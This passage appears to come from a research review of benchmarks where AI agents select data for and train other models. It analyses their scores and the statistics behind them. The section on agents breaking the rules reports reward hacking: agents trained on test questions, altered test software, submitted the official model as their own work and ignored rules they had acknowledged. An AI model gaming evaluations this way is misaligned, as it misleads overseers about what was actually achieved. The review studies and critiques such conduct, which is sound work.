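| 4 | Take 2,000 from each image group | 33.23 | Effective, shallow |
| 5 | More object scenes, fewer COCO photographs and book covers | 32.56 | Shallow |
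| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each other group | 33.63 | Grounded, effective |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each other group | 32.95 | Grounded |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, more text in pictures | 33.70 | Grounded, effective |
| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, much more text and object scenes | 33.02 | Grounded, shallow |
| 10 | 2,000 from COCO, a little more of two other groups | 33.74 | Grounded, effective |

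After the second round, the agent only adjusted how many examples came from each group. It never tried to identify the useful examples within a group by removing near-duplicates or checking which ones were difficult for the target model. Kang and colleagues call this the execution-research gap. The agents could run every part of the process but seldom explored different kinds of method. On average across its sessions, Claude Code tried something new in 27% of rounds, and 47% of rounds were shallow.

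The agent also inferred a lot from small differences. Round 10 beat round 8 by 0.04 points, while the model's score on the MMMU test fell from 34.1 to 30.0 and its score on another test rose by nearly three points. In a different session, an agent repeated one of its policies with a new random seed, so that the same rule picked different examples. The score fell from 33.12 to 32.32, a bigger change than most of the improvements in the table.

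The agents sometimes reached opposite conclusions. In round 7 above, the agent decided that 3,000 COCO examples out of 10,000 was too many, but the best policy in another session took 3,000 out of 8,000 and scored 33.97. Much of the noise in the scores comes from MMMU, a set of college-level questions. When one agent increased its selection from 8,000 examples to 9,000 in the same proportions, the MMMU score fell from 35.3 to 26.7, which accounts for nearly all of the one-point drop in the average.

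So the narrow search may have been only part of the problem. An agent that tried a promising new method once could easily have discarded it because it scored low by chance.

### Making the agent apply published methods

Kang and colleagues then tried four scaffolds, or extra instructions and procedures around the agent. A list of possible strategies and a library of short research paper summaries were optional. The other two scaffolds were compulsory. In "self-research", the agent had to write down an observation and a hypothesis before each round, citing evidence from earlier results. In "adapt papers", it had to choose a published method, explain why it applied, and turn it into a working policy. It also had to rotate between categories of method. The table shows Claude Code's results.

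| Instructions | Average of the sessions' best scores | Highest score | New (%) | Grounded (%) | Effective (%) | Shallow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27 | 57 | 30 | 47 |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43 | 51 | 23 | 46 |
| Library of papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38 | 70 | 27 | 37 |
| Self-research | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34 | 91 | 23 | 9 |
| Adapt papers | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

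The optional help changed what the agent tried but barely affected its scores. The agent often described a more sophisticated method but then implemented a simple one, such as another change in proportions.

Self-research made the agent's reasoning look much better but worsened its results. One likely reason is that the agent kept finding explanations for noise. In one note, it blamed a fall in its MMMU score on fewer book covers, then on the extra examples of text in pictures. It also wrote that the score had fallen to 26.0 in that round, but the recorded score was 28.7. A round can therefore be labeled "grounded" even when its evidence is weak or wrong.

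The labels for the compulsory scaffolds are also partly circular. If the instructions require every round to cite a paper and forbid a list of simple tricks, nearly every round will look grounded and few will look shallow. The same model that powered the agent also assigned the labels. The scores are therefore better evidence than the labels of whether the scaffold helped.

In the best session under "adapt papers", the agent's first five policies removed duplicates, grouped similar examples or had a model rate their quality. All five scored below that session's random baseline of 32.19. In the sixth round, the agent adapted EL2N, a method that favours examples a model gets most wrong early in training. The agent ran the untrained target model on 50,000 examples and picked the 10,000 with the highest loss. This policy scored 33.71.

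The agent noticed that the new model did worse at reading text and at open-ended answers, and suspected that some high-loss examples were simply corrupt. Three rounds later it added a filter. Suppose that $\ell_i$ is the target model's loss on the whole of example $i$, and $a_i$ is its loss on the response alone. The policy selects

$$\text{the 10,000 examples with the highest } \ell_i \text{ among those with } a_i \le a_{95}$$

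where $a_{95}$ is the value that 95% of the examples fall below. The first part looks for difficult examples, and the second removes those with the strangest responses. This policy scored 34.9, which is 73% of the full gain. By comparison, 100,000 examples from ICONS scored 34.5 and 100,000 from ARDS scored 34.1, so the agent's policy did slightly better with a tenth of the training data.

The agent found a problem in its own result, formed a sensible idea about the cause, and tested it, which is much closer to research than changing the proportions. The link to the literature was looser, since the paper it cited for the filter is about writing better image captions.

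The score of 34.9 is probably a little high by chance, since three of the four policies that picked high-loss examples scored 33.7, including a later one with the same kind of filter. All four scored 54 to 58 on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, against 50 for the random baseline. Picking high-loss examples therefore seems to beat random selection, at least on these tests, but it is less certain how much the filter helped.

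The policy may not work as well elsewhere. *ICONS* (Wu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that using EL2N, a measure of difficulty, to choose 20% of the same pool did worse than random selection. It lowered the MMBench score from 62.2 to 53.2, whereas the agent's version raised it. The agent measured difficulty differently and chose a much smaller set, and either difference could explain the opposite results. Pandia and colleagues also found that choosing difficult text examples often did no better than choosing at random.

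The scaffold was also unreliable. Claude Code's worst session under "adapt papers" reached only 32.6, about the same as the best of ten random draws. But Codex's results give the method some support. In single sessions, Codex scored 33.5 with the task alone, 33.0 with self-research and 34.3 with "adapt papers". These scores rank the three conditions in the same order as Claude Code's.

### Longer searches

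Kang and colleagues also ran sessions of up to 50 rounds, and the average result kept improving without a clear plateau. With no scaffold, the gains came gradually. With "adapt papers", Claude Code found its best policy within the first ten rounds, and further rounds mainly helped the weaker sessions catch up. The researchers conclude that a developer who has run out of new data can use computing power to search for a better selection.

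Some improvement is guaranteed, however, because a session's result is its best score. Suppose an agent learns nothing and every round's score is a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. On average,

$$\text{best of 10} \approx \mu + 1.54\,\sigma, \qquad \text{best of 50} \approx \mu + 2.25\,\sigma$$

For random selections, $\mu$ was 31.9 and $\sigma$ was 0.3. The formula predicts that the best of ten would score about 32.4, close to the actual 32.5. Going from 10 rounds to 50 would add 0.2 points by luck alone, and more if the agent's policies vary more than random selections do. Continued improvement over a long search is evidence of learning only if it is faster than this. A simple check would be to retrain on the winning selection with a new seed, or to score the winning model on tests the agent never saw.

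### Whether the agents matched human methods

Kang and colleagues conclude that agents match strong published methods without any special help. They have good evidence that the agents beat random selection. In Claude Code's session above, all ten policies scored higher than the average random selection, and nine scored higher than the best of ten random selections. They also compare the agent's best score with the best random score, which fairly accounts for luck.

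They make no such allowance for ICONS and ARDS. Claude Code leads ICONS by 0.4 points. The formula suggests that the best of ten different sets of 10,000 drawn from the ICONS selection would score about 33.8, slightly above Claude Code's 33.7. The ten policies in the session above averaged 33.1, slightly below ICONS. The ranking of the agents is equally uncertain, since Claude Code scored 34.2 with Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.7.

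The same eight tests guided the search and graded the result. The contamination check stops an agent from copying test questions into the training set, but not from choosing whatever mix happens to suit these tests. ICONS and ARDS didn't have this advantage to the same extent. ICONS works as follows:

1. Estimate. For each training example, it calculates how far one training step on that example would lower the model's loss on sample questions from each of ten tests.
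2. Vote. Each test votes for the 20% of examples that help it most.
3. Select. The examples with the most votes go into the training set.

Only two of those ten tests are among Curation-Bench's eight. Yang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Data Selection Matters*, designed ARDS for a different purpose, to make models less sensitive to biases such as the position of the right answer. ARDS doesn't use data from the final tests.

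ICONS and ARDS were also used outside their normal range. Wu and colleagues built ICONS to select 20% of the pool, or 133,000 examples, which kept 98.6% of the performance of a model trained on everything. Yan et al. (2025), in *CoIDO*, likewise report 98.2% for a 20% selection. To get 10,000 examples, Kang and colleagues drew at random from the published ICONS selection instead of taking its highest-ranked examples, and did the same with ARDS. The agents' lead over ICONS shrank to 0.2 points with 20,000 examples and 0.1 with 50,000.

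LESS, the method that ICONS extends, is a fairer comparison. Kang and colleagues built their own version and used it to select data for the same tests as the agents. Its selection took about as much computing power as ten rounds of an agent's search. LESS averaged 33.6 over three runs, without picking the best of ten, so it did at least as well as Claude Code with no scaffold.

None of these comparisons includes a person doing the agent's job. ICONS, ARDS and LESS are fixed procedures that people designed in advance. A data specialist given the same ten rounds and feedback would surely adjust the policy too, and might well beat all of them. The results support the claim that agents can find selections about as good as those from some published methods, but they don't show how agents compare with human curators.

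The strongest result comes from a smaller experiment with a different kind of model, CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. CLIP was trained from scratch on pairs that Claude Code selected from a pool of 8.77 million. Its average accuracy on 38 tests was 16.6%, compared with 14.7% for the best published filter and 13.4% for training on the whole pool. The lead over the best published filter is several times the variation between runs, so picking the best of ten is unlikely to explain it. The same 38 tests were used both to guide the search and to grade it, although a selection is less likely to suit 38 tests by accident than eight.

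A later benchmark, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), requires agents to improve a model in several areas at once and adds separate tests of whether the improvement generalises. That should make it harder for an agent to succeed by optimising for a few known tests.

### Selecting data for a smaller model

Claude and GPT-5.4 are far more capable than the models they selected data for, so this is not self-training. It also differs from ordinary distillation, because the agent chooses among existing examples rather than writing the text that the target model learns from. In one extension, the agent could rewrite the examples with the help of a small Qwen model. This raised the score to 34.7 after 20 rounds, but it added material from outside the pool.

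Selection helped less when the target model was stronger. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a newer model already trained to follow instructions, random selection scored 63.1 and Claude Code's selection scored 63.5. The gain was also 0.4 with an older Qwen model. If scores vary as much for these models as for LLaVA, the best of ten equally good selections would show about the same gain by chance.

Compute is another obstacle to using this method on an agent's own successor. Each round in the main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single processor. An agent selecting data for a model as large as itself would need many runs that each take far more compute, or would have to test its selections on a small model first. Small models were a good guide to pre-training data in *DataComp-LM*, but Curation-Bench did not test whether selections that work for a 7-billion-parameter model also work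 for a much larger one.

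## AI agents that design training data for hard tasks

The agents in Curation-Bench chose from existing examples. For harder tasks, such as repairing software, there may be no suitable pool of examples, so a data curator has to work out what the model gets wrong, create examples that teach it to do better, and check that they work. *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents this job.

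### The task

The researchers tested four agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Terra. The target model was a Qwen base model with 35 billion weights. Each agent had up to 16 hours and $500 worth of training to raise the target model's score on one test, in the following loop:

1. Diagnose. The agent reads a description of the test, some public sample tasks, and records of the target model's failures.
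2. Build. It creates training examples, which can be anything from a solved maths problem to a complete record of someone repairing a program, and decides how to check them.
3. Train. A shared service fine-tunes a fresh copy of the target model with LoRA. The agent can choose a few settings but can't change the training code.
4. Test. The trained model attempts the test, and the agent receives the score, transcripts and error messages.
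5. Revise or stop. The agent changes its data and tries again, or submits its best model, which then retakes the test for its official score.

The rules forbid training on the test tasks themselves.

All four agents used Opus 4.8 to write the reasoning and sample solutions, so this is distillation rather than self-training. Each agent decided what Opus 4.8 should write.

Three of the tests are versions of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a model completes tasks by typing commands. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and AIME 2026 covers competition maths. The table gives the official percentages.

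| Test | Before training | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12 | 46 | 35 | 33 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 20.2 | 12.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61 | 56 | 52 | 65 | 64 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 40.8 | 49.2 | 53.3 | 33.3 |

The gains on SWE-bench Verified are far too large to be luck, and they took little data. Sonnet 5 raised the score from 12% to 35% with only 50 training records, although each record was a long series of actions. On GPQA, where the target model started at 61%, two of the agents seem to have lowered its score.

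Smaller differences mean little, because each figure comes from a single run and most of the tests used only 100 tasks. Sonnet 5's best model for GPQA scored 64% in the agent's own test and 52% on the same questions in the official test. The ranking of the agents is therefore uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on four tests, but a different agent won each version of SWE-bench.

### Whether the agents learned from feedback

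In 14 of the 24 combinations of agent and test (58.33%), a later attempt beat the agent's first valid one. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that agents can improve their data by using feedback.

It is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that an agent learns nothing, so that its $n$ attempts are equally good and differ only by luck. Ignoring ties, the chance that the best score comes after the first attempt is

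$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

which is 75% for four attempts and 80% for five. The agents made between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5. With any set of run lengths that fits those figures, luck alone would put the best score after the first attempt in at least 66% of runs. Ties would lower that number, but 58% is still no evidence that later attempts were better on average.

The paper's other main figure, 78.26%, also needs careful interpretation. Of the 23 searches that continued after reaching their best score, 18 (78.26%) ended on a lower score and the other five matched it. These were the only possible outcomes, since no later attempt can beat the best one. It is more useful to know that only one of the 24 searches ended the first time it reached its best score. If the agents had been improving steadily, most would have ended that way.

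An agent could submit an earlier model, so these declines didn't directly lower the official scores, but they did waste money. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet 5 reached its best score after about $75 of training, then spent another $82 without improving on it.

Some individual gains are too large to explain by luck. On AIME, the median gain from an agent's first attempt to its best was 25 percentage points. Agents can evidently improve a lot, but not reliably, and more feedback doesn't guarantee another large gain.

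### Teaching a model to finish the job

GPT-5.6 Sol's work on SWE-bench Pro shows how an agent can use feedback well. The agent started with records of repairs that had passed when the code was run, but the model trained on them scored only 3%.

The agent studied the failures and added examples in which the solver reviews its changes, checks that they work and submits the result. Over the next few attempts, the score rose to 8%. The agent then added artificial endings to teach the model to submit its work, and the score fell to 7%. When it used endings from real successful submissions instead, the score reached 9%.

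Each step is only one to three tasks out of 100, so the order of the last few versions could easily be luck. The rise from 0% before training to 9% is more convincing. The idea also makes sense, because a model that finds the right repair but never submits it gets no credit. Still, the search cost about $300, and the model failed 91 of the 100 tasks.

### A model that tried to improve itself

Meng and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to self-improvement. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was both the agent, running in Claude Code, and the target. Opus 4.8, an outside model, still wrote the sample solutions. Before training, Kimi K2.6 solved 33% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks.

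| Attempt | Training data | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 solved software tasks, with long and forceful training | Stopped early |
| 2 | The same approach, with shorter training | 8 |
| 3 | 300 short solutions based on known correct repairs | 10 |
| 4 | Longer, step-by-step solutions, with gentler training | 21 |
| 5 | 10 of the original model's own successful runs | 16 |
| 6 | One tiny example, with almost no training | 22 |
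| 7 | 300 solutions again, with the commands reformatted | 21 |

The agent fixed mistakes along the way. After the second attempt, it found that its conversion program had dropped the software tools' replies, so the model had been learning from conversations with half the content missing. But no attempt reached 33%, and the agent submitted the sixth model, which was practically untrained. The run cost about $739.

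The agent used the sixth attempt to check whether training itself was lowering the score. One training step on a 39-token example should leave a model almost unchanged, so the model should have scored about 33%, but it scored 22%. Chance might explain a gap of 11 tasks in 100, though that would be unusually large. The trained copies might also have run under slightly different conditions from the original. In that case, 22% is the fairer baseline, and the fourth and seventh attempts neither helped nor hurt.

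Either way, the agent failed to improve Kimi K2.6. This model was also harder to improve than the Qwen model because it had already made the easy gains that come from learning to follow instructions. The Qwen model had never had that training.

### Traits of the stronger runs

Sonnet 5's first eight attempts on AIME all scored 15% or less, about half the target model's score before training. Small revisions made little difference, but the ninth attempt scored 55% after the agent switched to a different kind of data. This suggests that much depends on finding the right problem to fix, though several things changed at once, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

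The better runs also used checks more dependable than a model's opinion. For maths, agents kept solutions whose answers agreed. For software, they kept repairs that worked when run. The maths check is weaker because, as with any majority vote, most answers can agree and still be wrong.

Results also depended on which part of an example the target model learned to imitate. In one set of experiments on SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 39% when trained on only the final action and 8% when trained on every turn. Meng and colleagues caution that training settings also changed between attempts, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the data.

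The last trait was keeping the best model found so far, which protects the result from later mistakes but doesn't improve the data.

More thinking by the agent may also help. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 5 built a training set of 149 records at its maximum reasoning effort, compared with 50 at a lower setting, and the official score was 52% instead of 35%. However, it also spent more than twice as much on training, and there was only one run at each setting.

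### Giving the agent control of all the training

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more freedom. Each agent receives a base model, the name of a test, internet access and ten hours on one powerful processor. It can use any data and any training method, but it must not train on the test questions, alter the test software or submit a different model.

The benchmark combines four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests. The overall score weights each test $i$ by

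$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{official}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score and $s_i^{\text{official}}$ is the average for the versions their own developers trained to follow instructions. Tests on which developers gained least therefore count most.

In the original March 2026 results, the best agent was Claude Code running Opus 4.6. The table compares it with the base models, prompted with and without worked examples.

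| Test | Base models | Base models with worked examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
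| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

In ten hours, the agent tripled the base models' average score. But apart from function calling, which means writing a correctly formatted request to another program, it improved scores about as much as few-shot prompting did.

The base models scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing. They often failed to answer in the required format, which a few worked examples or a little fine-tuning could correct. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. Getting close to the official versions' scores would probably take more advanced methods.

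Most agents relied on ordinary fine-tuning and spent their time revising the data and settings. Only Claude-based agents tried reinforcement learning, and they always used it as a second stage. Many agents stopped hours before the time limit.

### Beating the official model at one task

An agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's instruction-following version. An agent also trained another small model, SmolLM3-3B, to score 91%. The official version scored 84%, even though its developers had specifically trained it to use tools.

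These are real achievements for ten hours on one processor. However, Google's model had to hold a conversation, write code and handle many languages, while the agent could ignore everything except one test. If Google's engineers had spent ten hours on function calling alone, they might well have beaten 89%.

The 89% run may also have trained on test questions. The public dataset for this test has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. If the judge detects this, the run receives the base model's score, so the 89% run presumably passed the check. But the judge is a language model and can miss violations.

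### When agents break the rules

The easiest way for an agent that controls training data to hack its reward is to put the test into the training set. This raises the score, but the model may have learned only the test answers.

A review of newer agents on PostTrainBench found 23 apparent cases of contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly. Others copied them into supposedly new examples, sometimes with superficial changes, or studied the test closely enough to write close substitutes. After several failed attempts, one agent gave up on training and submitted the official model instead. In earlier trials, an agent had altered the test software to inflate its score.

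Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring agent, also had the most contamination flags, 12 in 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with none, so an agent can score well without cheating. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways around the rules, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak because there were so few agents.

Agents often broke rules they had acknowledged earlier. In one run, an agent noted after about two and a half hours that it was not allowed to generate training data with an outside model. After several more hours of failed training, it did so anyway. The researchers suspect that the instruction had dropped out of the text the agent could see. If so, the violation was closer to forgetting than to deliberate cheating, though the score would be just as misleading.

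The agents found these shortcuts while working on the task, and their own weights didn't change. This differs from the collapse in which a model learned to answer 1 to every question because training itself rewarded that behaviour.

### Newer agents and better procedures

Scores have risen quickly since March, partly from newer models and partly from giving the agent a better way to work.

In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) wrote procedures based on human experience of training models. The agent has to check its data against the format of the test, do a small trial run before a full one, examine sample answers and keep a log. These procedures raised the average score from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 as the agent's model, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

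Tests with one target model suggest that the data procedures mattered least. Removing them lowered the score from 32.6 to 29.1, while removing the training procedures lowered it to 20.2. But an agent with no procedures scored 26.7, higher than the agent missing only the training procedures, so probably either some of these differences are noise or the other procedures work badly without the training procedures.

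*TrainExplorer* (2026) addresses agents' tendency to stick with their first idea. It gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to use in listing possible strategies. The agent then changes either the data or the training method, but not both at once, so that it can tell what caused any change in the score. When both systems used GLM-5.2, Claude Code changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer.

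The table shows results on the seven tests, averaged over the four base models.

| Agent | AIME 2025 | Function calling | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.0 | 75.9 | 23.2 |
| AutoTrainess with GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 96.8 | 26.9 |
| Claude Code with GLM-5.2 | 7.8 | 47.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 10.8 | 47.1 | 32.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5 | 94.4 | 36.2 |
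| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 11.4 | 92.0 | 39.0 |
| Official versions | 29.2 | 85.0 | 51.1 |

TrainExplorer closed 72% of the gap between the base models and the official versions, twice the share Opus 4.6 closed in March. Unlike the March results, this result is well above what worked examples in a prompt achieved. Results on competition maths remain far behind.

Both parts of TrainExplorer seem to help. With the smallest base model, TrainExplorer scored 37.8 overall, compared with 32.5 without the library and 34.2 when the agent could change several things at once. Making Claude Code adapt published methods also gave the best average in Curation-Bench, so two benchmarks now give some support to the idea that agents need a push to look beyond their first approach.

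### Training an agent to train other models

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, fine-tuned the agent's own model on records of past training work. They collected 350 complete runs in which agents had trained models for a wide range of tests. To qualify, a run had to follow the rules and satisfy

$$g = \frac{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}} > 0.5$$

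which means that it closed more than half the gap between the base model and the official version.

A successful run can still contain bad decisions, just as a rationale with the right answer can contain bad reasoning. GLM-5.3 therefore judged each decision in the runs three times, on the agent's analysis, its choice and how it carried the choice out. A majority settled each point. If $q(d)$ is 1 when decision $d$ passes and 0 when it fails, each message $a$ gets the weight

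$$z_a = \prod_{d \in D(a)} q(d)$$

where $D(a)$ is the set of decisions connected with that message. One bad decision makes the weight zero. The model can still read the message as context but doesn't learn to write it. About three-quarters of the messages counted in training.

GLM-5.3 was filtering its own training data. The researchers then tested it as an agent on a newer version of PostTrainBench, with Qwen3-4B as the only base model and no function calling. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

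| Agent | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Creative writing | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agent (base model) | 3.3 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 38.5 | 36.6 |
| GLM-5.3, trained on every message | 25.3 | 32.1 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
| GLM-5.3, trained on the filtered messages | 26.7 | 33.9 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 21.0 | 38.4 | 89.3 | 50.8 |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 93.7 | 53.7 |
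| Official version | 53.3 | 44.6 | 86.8 | 61.2 |

Most of the 11.7-point gain came from the runs themselves. GLM-5.3's judgements added a modest 2.6 points, probably not just because the model trained on less text. A different filter kept a similar amount of text by choosing the steps most important to the outcome, which can still be bad steps to imitate, and it scored only 43.2.

The training runs contained material related to HumanEval, one of the six tests, but this can't explain much of the improvement. HumanEval makes up 11.5% of the overall score and rose by 4.3 points, so it contributed about half a point.

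The small models that Fable 5.1 trained beat the official version in writing, health advice and coding, but scored less than half as high as the official version on AIME. So even the best agents are much worse at training small models for hard reasoning than for tasks that depend more on style and format.

Zheng and colleagues did not close the loop. The improved GLM-5.3 trained a small Qwen model, not its own successor.

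### Improving several subjects at once

An agent that trains a model for one test can ignore any damage to the model's other abilities. *ParetoRSI-Gym* makes agents train a single model for maths, science, medicine, finance and code together. Over five rounds, the agent finds public datasets on Hugging Face, chooses examples from them and fine-tunes the model. The agent sees the model's scores on one set of questions, but the final results come from a set it never sees.

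The strongest agent was Claude Code running Opus 5. The table gives results on the hidden questions for two of the three base models, taken from the round that scored best on the visible questions.

| Subject | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Ministral-3-3B before | Ministral-3-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 | 34.6 |
| Science | 31.9 | 33.3 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| Medicine | 39.4 | 43.7 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
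| Finance | 24.5 | 24.5 | 17.6 | 19.6 |
| Code | 65.0 | 71.9 | 26.7 | 39.3 |

The average gain across all three models and five subjects was 2.3 percentage points. The paper also reports this as a relative gain of 9.2%, but that figure depends heavily on low starting scores. For example, Ministral's rise in medicine counts as 63%, while Qwen's seven-point rise in code counts as only 11%. Ministral also often failed at first to end its answers with an option letter, so part of its gain in medicine came from learning the format. The other two agents did worse on average. Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and an agent called CheetahClaw lost 0.3.

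The gains carried over to hidden questions, which is better evidence than a score on the questions that guided the search. However, in four of the five subjects the hidden questions came from the same test as the visible ones, and only code had a separate test.

Maths scores generally fell. The models from Claude Code's last round lost between 2.4 and 6.7 points in maths, depending on the base model. More rounds didn't solve the problem, because gains in one subject often came with losses in another. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the last round was not the best on the visible questions.

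The agents also adapted their data little to the model they were training. Two runs by the same agent shared more datasets than two runs by different agents, and training the same base model didn't increase the overlap. An agent that diagnosed each model's weaknesses would presumably choose different data for different models.

As with AutoTrainess, the results depended on the software around the model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on Qwen3-4B, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from one run.

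### Training away unwanted behaviour

Agents seem to have had more success at correcting a model's behaviour than at teaching it hard skills. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent used fine-tuning to reduce problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and political bias. It did better than methods that didn't adapt to the results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude-based agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The agents proposed training methods and training data to improve scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

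Anthropic reports that the agents found a fix for each of the ten problems without reducing the models' capabilities. The best methods also worked on safety tests that the researchers had withheld, and in Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations with a user who is trying to provoke bad behaviour. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. This is stronger evidence that the improvements generalise than RSIBench-Data provides, because RSIBench-Data uses the same tasks to guide the search and to calculate the final score.

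The study also compared the agents with human researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the people closed 20%. The gap is the distance between the original model's score and a perfect one:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{100 - s_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, if a model started at 60 out of 100, closing 85% of the gap would bring it to 94 and closing 20% would bring it to 68.

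The two figures aren't directly comparable. The agents reached 85% by repeatedly testing and revising their methods, whereas the human figure is for ideas experienced researchers proposed. A researcher whose first idea closed 20% of the gap might have closed much more after seeing the result and trying again. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same number of training runs, or match the researchers' ideas against each agent's first proposal.

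Repeated testing is also an advantage of using agents, since they can run many more experiments than a person would have time for. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, likewise report that agents outperformed human researchers when they could propose ideas, run experiments and revise. The agents were studying how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one.

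Neither result isolates the effect of data curation. In the study of bad behaviour, an agent could change the training method as well as the data, so a better method may account for some of its lead. The agents also had a clear target, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests could already measure, so an agent could check after each attempt whether its new data had helped.
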